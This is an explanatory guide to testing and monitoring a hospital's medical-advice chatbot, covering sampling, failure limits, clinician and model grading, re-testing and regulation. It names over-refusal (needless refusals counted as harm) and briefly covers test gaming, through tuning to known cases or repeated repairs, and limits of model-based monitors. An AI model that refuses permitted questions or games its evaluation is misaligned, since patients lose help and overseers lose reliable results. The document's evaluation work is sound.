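The best source of inputs is a supervised pilot, in which the chatbot drafts each reply and a nurse approves it before the patient sees it. The pilot also shows how common each kind of question is. If 20 of 2,000 pilot conversations are emergencies, the estimated share is 1%, with a 95% interval of about 0.6% to 1.5%. In full service, that would be about 300 to 770 emergencies a month. Patients may write differently when they know a nurse is reading, so the hospital should check the share again after release.

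A pilot can't supply enough emergencies for the test. If one conversation in a hundred is an emergency, the hospital would need 100,000 conversations to collect 1,000 emergencies, which would take two months of full service. It can find more in old patient portal messages and recordings of calls to the nurse line, where ill people have described their symptoms in their own words. The team should use only what callers volunteered, because the nurse's questions will have drawn out details that a chatbot might never ask for. Public chat logs can add variety in wording, but they contain few local patients.

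Clinicians then write cases to fill the remaining gaps, such as emergencies too rare to appear in the records. The team labels every case with its source and reports results for real and written cases separately. If the chatbot misses 2% of the written emergencies and 8% of the real ones, the combined rate depends largely on how many of each the team included. Before testing, staff remove names and addresses from the real messages but keep ages, medicines and past illnesses, because these can change the correct answer.

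The hospital uses three strata: routine questions (90% of conversations), medication questions (9%) and emergencies (1%). Clinicians assign each case by what was wrong with the patient, as far as the records show, rather than by the wording of the message. Someone having a heart attack who asks for indigestion tablets is therefore counted as an emergency, although software that sorts messages by keyword would class the question as routine. If one routine conversation in 1,000 were a hidden emergency, the service would receive 45 a month, but a random sample of 1,000 routine questions would contain only about one. The team therefore adds a set of disguised emergencies and reports the results for that set separately.

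The 1,000 emergencies also need to come from many different patients. If the team wrote 20 versions of each of 50 cases, with a correlation of 0.5 between versions of the same case, the 1,000 versions would be about as informative as 95 independent cases.

Each sampled conversation provides one prefix, which ends with the message where the patient asks for advice. The failure rate is the share of conversations in which the model's next reply is dangerous. A reply that asks a sensible question passes, unless the patient's messages already show that they need an ambulance.

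### Testing the whole service

The team sends these inputs through the same website that patients will use, with the system prompt, leaflet search, filters and handover to nurses switched on. It also has to test each safeguard on ordinary messages. In the TORTUS case, one safeguard removed invented content and worked both in virtual tests and in real use. Another, which blocked attempts to manipulate the tool, greatly reduced out-of-scope content in virtual tests but had no significant effect in real use, because real users weren't trying to manipulate anything. That safeguard may still be worth having in case some users do.

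Because the chatbot answers from leaflets, graders also check whether the leaflets support what it says. Corbeil and colleagues used a test that labels each sentence of an answer as supported, unsupported, contradictory or not needed. A supported sentence can still be dangerous if the search found a leaflet for the wrong condition, so clinicians still judge the advice as well.

The main test takes one answer to each prompt, because new prompts are more informative about the failure rate than repeated ones. A separate test repeats 50 emergency prompts 20 times each to look for inconsistent advice. If the chatbot fails on a prompt 10% of the time, 20 answers have an 88% chance of including at least one failure. Broadwater recommends a small calibration run first, to estimate how common failures are and how many answers each prompt needs. He also warns that conditions on the company's servers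 may make repeated answers correlated, which is a good reason to spread the repetitions over several days.

A few dozen volunteers acting out cases in full conversations can reveal problems that single replies don't show, such as patients misunderstanding the advice or failing to mention the right symptoms. That is too few volunteers to estimate a failure rate.

### Grading the answers

At two minutes per answer, a clinician needs 100 hours to grade 3,000 answers. A second clinician spends another 33 hours independently grading the 1,000 emergency answers, and a third settles disagreements. This is a lot of work but manageable for a hospital group planning a service of this size.

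Before the test, clinicians write down what a safe answer to each case must include. An omission counts as a failure if it could lead the patient to do something dangerous. For example, an answer about the maximum dose of paracetamol should warn that many cold remedies also contain it, but it can leave out the drug's history. Most of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found in medical advice were omissions, so a test that counts only wrong statements would miss many severe errors.

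It also helps to mix in some replies that nurses wrote to similar messages, without telling the graders which are which, to measure how safe the existing service is. Some of the Airlock's expert advisers wanted automated transcription to make fewer than one error in 100, while clinicians conceded that they couldn't guarantee more than 99% accuracy in their own transcription. A hospital that demands perfection from a chatbot may keep a less safe alternative, and it won't know this unless it measures the alternative too.

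A second model also grades every answer, so the team can calibrate it against the clinicians' grades. If the clinicians find 55 failures and the model catches 50 of them, its sensitivity is about 91%, with a 95% interval of roughly 80% to 97%. If it also flags 29 of the 2,945 safe answers, its false-positive rate is about 1%. The model will be most useful after release, when there are too many conversations for clinicians to read.

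A grading model can't replace the clinicians in the release test. The hospital wants very few dangerous answers to routine questions, and even if clinicians checked 500 answers that the model had passed and found nothing wrong, up to 0.6% of all the answers it passes could still be failures. In the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop*, participants also warned that a grading model may share blind spots with the system it grades. Using a model from a different developer may reduce this risk, and clinicians can test for it by writing some deliberately faulty answers and checking whether the grading model flags them.

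### Setting the limits before seeing the results

The hospital sets a separate limit on the failure rate for each hazard and records it before anyone runs the test. Otherwise, someone who has seen five failures in 1,000 answers (0.5%) could easily argue that 0.6% had always been acceptable.

Percentages are hard to judge, so the clinicians convert them into numbers of patients. A limit of 1% on missed emergencies allows up to five a month. A limit of 1% on dangerous answers about medication allows up to 45 a month, as does a limit of 0.1% on dangerous answers to routine questions. The hospital also allows needless refusals in up to 5% of routine and medication conversations, and needless trips to hospital in up to 1% of routine ones. The last limit could send 450 extra people a month to the emergency department, or 15 a day, so the department should help set it.

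Setting a limit lower than five missed emergencies a month would require much more testing. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, or one missed emergency every two months, the team would have to test about 3,000 emergencies without a failure, which is as many as the service receives in six months. The limit therefore depends on both what the hospital wants and how much testing it can do. If five a month still seems like far too many, the hospital can add protection that doesn't depend on the model, such as a permanent notice on the page telling people with chest pain or trouble breathing to call an ambulance.

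### Working through the sample

If the team drew 3,000 conversations at random, it would get about 2,700 routine questions, 270 medication questions and 30 emergencies. Even if the chatbot handled all 30 emergencies safely, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate for emergencies would be nearly 10%, so the team could not rule out almost 50 missed emergencies a month.

The team instead tests 1,000 conversations from each stratum and gets the following results for dangerous answers.

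| Stratum | Conversations a month | Limit | Failures in 1,000 | 95% upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine questions | 45,000 | 0.1% | 0 | 0.30% | Undecided |
| Medication questions | 4,500 | 1% | 5 | 1.05% | Undecided |
| Emergencies | 500 | 1% | 50 | 6.3% | Failed |

Weighting the three failure rates by their shares of conversations gives

0.90 × 0% + 0.09 × 0.5% + 0.01 × 5% = 0.095%,

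or about 48 dangerous answers a month. The usual formula gives a standard error of only 0.02 percentage points, but it treats the routine failure rate as exactly zero. The data allow a routine rate of up to 0.3%, which would add 0.27 points to the total. That is another 135 dangerous answers a month, nearly three times as many as the test found in the other two strata together.

The next step is different for each of the three strata. More tests won't make the emergency result acceptable, since even the lower end of its 95% interval is about 3.7%. The hospital has to repair the chatbot and then test it on new emergencies, because the developers will have studied the old ones. For medication questions, the estimated rate is half the limit, but the upper bound is just above it, so another 1,000 tests could show whether the rate is below the limit. For routine questions, 1,000 tests can't show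 that the rate is below 0.1%, even with no failures, so most of the next samples should be routine questions.

The team has to plan this second round in advance, because if it kept adding samples until the result looked good, it would sometimes pass an unsafe chatbot by luck. With one planned extension, it can use 97.5% confidence instead of 95% each time it checks the results, which keeps the overall chance of wrongly passing a stratum below 5%. Routine questions then need about 3,700 safe answers, including the first 1,000. Medication questions would pass with 10 failures in 2,000.

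Even if the true failure rate on routine questions were 0.02%, one-fifth of the limit, there would be about a 50% chance of at least one failure in 3,700 answers. The team could allow for this by planning a larger sample in which one or two failures are acceptable.

Repeated repairs create a similar problem. To pass the emergency test at 95% confidence, a chatbot can fail at most four times in 1,000. A chatbot that truly fails 1% of the time has about a 3% chance of passing. If the developers made ten trivial changes and ran a new test after each, it would have about a 25% chance of passing at least once. The hospital should therefore record every attempt and ask what each repair was meant to fix.

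A good chatbot can also fail the test. It would have only a 44% chance of passing if its true rate were 0.5%, and about a 95% chance if its true rate were 0.2%. The developers should therefore aim for a rate well below the limit.

Survey statisticians have a rule for dividing samples when the aim is the most precise overall rate. The number for each stratum should be proportional to

w_s √(r_s(1 − r_s)),

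where w_s is the stratum's share of conversations and r_s is its expected failure rate. With expected rates of 0.02%, 0.5% and 5%, about 60% of the samples should be routine questions, 30% medication questions and 10% emergencies. If the hospital instead wants the most precise estimate of harm, it multiplies each term by the severity of a failure. Suppose a missed emergency counts 100 times as much as a dangerous routine answer, and a medication error counts ten times as much. The best division is then about 4% routine, 22% medication and 74% emergencies. The right sample depends on the decision it has to support, and a plan copied from another hospital may be answering a different question.

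### Why one average can't decide the release

If the hospital had set a single limit of 0.1% on the overall failure rate, the estimate of 0.095% would have been below it. The service could have opened even though it missed one emergency in 20, or about 25 a month.

Giving severe failures more weight helps, but the choice of weights can determine the result. Suppose the developers repair the chatbot and offer two versions. The table shows what each would do in a month.

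| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed emergencies | 4 | 1 |
| Other dangerous answers | 40 | 10 |
| Needless refusals | 500 | 6,000 |

If a missed emergency counts 100 points, another dangerous answer 10 and a needless refusal 0.1, a thousand refusals are as bad as one missed emergency. Version A then scores 850 and version B scores 800, where lower is better. If a refusal counts 0.05 points, B is much better, with 500 points to A's 825. If it counts 0.2, A is better, with 900 points to B's 1,400. Nobody knows the harm from a refusal that precisely, because it depends on whether the patient calls the nurse line, searches elsewhere or gives up.

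With separate limits, the hospital doesn't have to put every harm on one scale. Version B refuses about 12% of the routine and medication questions, well over the limit of 5%, so the developers have to reduce its refusals before the hospital can release it. Version A meets the refusal limit, but the hospital still needs test results showing that its dangerous answers are below their limits. A weighted score is useful for choosing between versions that have passed every limit, especially if the hospital tries several plausible weights. Stakeholders in the Airlock also preferred a framework that combines the frequency and severity of errors, rather than a single measure of precision. Clinicians there pointed out that the severity of an error is often clear only afterwards, so the hospital should revise its weights when it learns what happened to patients.

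An average can also hide failures within a stratum. A chatbot could pass the emergency limit and still miss most severe asthma attacks if the test included only a few asthma cases. The team should therefore read every failure, look for patterns, and treat several failures of the same kind as a reason to delay the release, even when the total is acceptable. It should also compare results by patients' age, sex and command of English, although a test of this size will reveal only large differences.

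### Options for a small hospital

A small hospital with 2,000 conversations a month receives about 20 emergencies a month if its patients resemble those of the larger group. At that rate, it would need 15 months to collect 300. It may also have no one who can spare 100 hours for grading.

The small hospital's cheapest option is to reuse someone else's test. If the supplier publishes failure rates for each stratum, the hospital can weight them by its own mix of conversations. Suppose 70% of its conversations are routine, 25% are about medicines and 5% are emergencies. With the failure rates in the sample above, its overall rate would be 0.375%, about four times that of the larger group. The hospital couldn't calculate this from an overall score alone. The calculation assumes that its patients describe their problems in a similar way and that it uses the same system prompt, leaflets and safeguards.

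The hospital should check those assumptions with a small test of its own. A clinician can grade the chatbot's answers to 300 emergencies in about ten hours, and if none fails, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1%. Ten hospitals could each contribute 30 real cases from their records and share the full set, which would be more varied than cases from any one hospital. They should not show the cases to the supplier, which could otherwise tune the chatbot to pass.

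The hospital can also make the service easier to test. It could limit the chatbot to appointments and directions, and send every message about symptoms or medicines to a nurse. Or it could have nurses approve every reply, at least at first. With 2,000 conversations a month and a minute for each, this would take about 33 hours a month. Nurses may check less carefully over time, because people tend to relax when a system is usually right. To test whether they still notice errors, the hospital could occasionally insert a faulty draft that the software blocks from reaching a patient.

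The Airlock workshop discussed a similar shortage of data for Eye2Gene, a tool for identifying inherited eye diseases. Each clinic sees few patients with these diseases, and genetic results that could confirm the tool's predictions may take a long time to arrive. Participants agreed that developers should design the monitoring before release and decide in advance which signals to watch. That advice also suits a small hospital, but even with careful planning, 20 emergencies a month provide less information than 500. If the hospital can neither share data nor supervise the replies, it has good reason not to offer urgent medical advice through a chatbot.

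### Monitoring after release

Suppose the larger group's repaired chatbot passes, and in use it misses one emergency and gives dangerous answers in 25 other conversations each month. If clinicians read 500 random conversations a month, they have a 77% chance of finding no dangerous answers. If the failure rate then doubled, that chance would still be 59%, so a random sample of this size would be a very poor way to detect the increase.

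The calibrated grader is a better monitor. With a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, it flags about 23 of the 26 dangerous answers each month, along with about 500 safe ones. Clinicians can read all the flagged answers in about 17 hours. If the failure rate doubled, they would confirm about 47 failures instead of 23, far more than chance would explain, whereas a rise to 29 could easily be chance. They should still read some unflagged conversations, because the grader may miss a new kind of failure.

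Missed emergencies are too rare to monitor in this way. A rise from one a month to two would be impossible to distinguish from chance. The team should therefore review each confirmed case the same day. It can also send 300 test emergencies through the live service every month and compare the results with those of earlier months. If a faulty update raised the failure rate on emergencies to 5%, this test would almost certainly detect it. Some of the test cases should be new each month, and the team has to exclude all test cases from its counts of real patients.

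The hospital should also monitor the mix of questions. In a bad flu season, emergencies might rise from 1% to 2% of conversations. OpenAI lists seasons and world events among the reasons past conversations may not match future ones. The hospital should report the rate within each stratum every month, so it can tell a change in the chatbot from a change in its patients.

The hospital can look for harm that happens after the conversation by asking patients for permission to check whether they came to the emergency department within three days. Staff then read the conversations of those who did. Some will have come because the chatbot correctly told them to. Others may have followed advice to stay at home until they became much worse, and a grader could have missed these cases. The hospital won't see patients who went elsewhere or died at home, so it can't use the records to calculate a complete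 rate of harm.

### Re-testing after a change

The hospital should keep its test cases and reuse them whenever the service changes. Participants in the Airlock workshop discussed how risky different changes are for tools built on language models. The table's first column and its levels of concern are based on that discussion, and the tests are suggestions for the invented hospital.

| Change | Workshop participants' view | Suggested test |
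|---|---|---|
| Small edits to the system prompt | Likely to be lower risk | 300 emergencies and a replay of 1,000 recent conversations |
| New leaflets for the chatbot to search | Potentially useful, but still needs structured evaluation | Questions on those subjects, plus the emergencies |
| A new version of the underlying model | Higher risk | The full release test |
| A very different group of patients, such as children | Likely to need reassessment | A new hazard list, a new pilot and the full test |

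These were participants' opinions, and the MHRA states that they are not its policy. Labelling prompt edits low-risk seems optimistic for a medical chatbot, since one added sentence about when to call an ambulance could affect its responses to every emergency. A short test takes little enough effort to run after every prompt edit.

Ten small edits might each pass a short test but together make the chatbot noticeably less cautious. The workshop participants strongly agreed that developers should track this cumulative effect. The hospital could compare each new version with the one that passed the last full test, rather than with last week's version, and repeat the full test at least twice a year.

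The comparison can be quite sensitive when both versions answer the same prompts. Suppose the old version fails on three of 1,000 emergency prompts and the new one fails on 12, including two prompts on which both fail. That leaves one prompt on which only the old version fails and ten on which only the new one does. If the versions were equally safe, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.2% of the time. The team should compare the safety of the answers, not their wording.

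A supplier may update the underlying model without warning, and developers in the Airlock noted that this can alter a product in ways that are hard to trace to a particular change. The hospital's contract should require notice of updates and allow the hospital to keep the old version until the new one has passed the evaluation.

The hospital also needs a fallback in case the service fails. Workshop participants said that a service might have to return to an earlier version or to working without AI, but that working without AI may be unrealistic once staffing has changed. If nurses had to handle all 50,000 conversations at ten minutes each, they would need more than 8,000 hours a month. The 5,000 conversations about medicines and emergencies would take about 830 hours. The hospital could therefore plan to close the routine part of the service during a failure and keep enough nurses available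 for medicines and emergencies.

### What regulators ask for

The hospital's design fits the direction regulators are moving, but they leave many details to developers and hospitals. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) observed in its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) that developers evaluate many AI devices mainly with past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict behaviour in changing real-world conditions. The FDA asked how people monitor devices in use, including those built on generative AI, what triggers a closer look, and how they balance expert review with automated checks. The document is explicitly not guidance, so the hospital can't treat it as a standard. Still, the hospital's monthly grading, emergency tests and re-testing rules would answer most of the FDA's questions.

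In the UK, AI that its maker intends for a medical purpose counts as a medical device. Regulations passed in 2024 strengthened the duty to monitor devices after release. The MHRA acknowledges that the current rules assume changes in performance are discrete and detectable, while some AI systems may change continuously and in ways that are hard to observe. It recommends thresholds that are clinically meaningful and statistically detectable. The invented hospital tries to meet both conditions by basing its limits on the number of patients affected and then checking whether the sample is large enough.

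The UK government accepted all 44 recommendations for a new framework on 6 October 2026, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). The recommendations are set out in the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026). One would let developers agree on certain updates in advance, along with limits on those updates. The FDA already uses such plans, according to Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare*, which also notes that the shift to continuous monitoring will mean more work for organisations that use AI. Another recommendation asks for contracts that clearly divide responsibilities between manufacturers and healthcare providers. Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) points out that the response doesn't change the law immediately.

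The European Union's AI Act also relies on intended purpose. It requires providers of high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices, to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy for that purpose and to monitor their systems after release. The EU changed the timetable for these duties in 2026, so a European hospital needs to check which dates apply to its service.

A chatbot that doesn't qualify as a medical device is outside the MHRA's remit. This may include a general-purpose chatbot whose maker doesn't intend it for medical use, even though many people ask it about their symptoms. It can be hard to tell whether a product qualifies. The Airlock examined a weight-loss service from Numan that combined test results reviewed by clinicians, a memory of past conversations and advice tailored to a patient's condition. Each feature looked low-risk by itself, but together they made the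 product seem more like a medical device than a wellness app.

Workshop participants gave weight to disclaimers when they discussed intended purpose in the abstract, but they relied much more on what a specific product did once they saw how it worked. The invented hospital's chatbot tells patients how urgently to seek care, so a notice that it offers "information only" would probably not keep it outside the device rules. The hospital should ask the regulator whether those rules apply before the pilot begins. If the hospital instead directs patients to a general chatbot that no device regulator has assessed, it can run the same 3,000 conversations through that chatbot, but it may be unable to delay an update or get a fault repaired.
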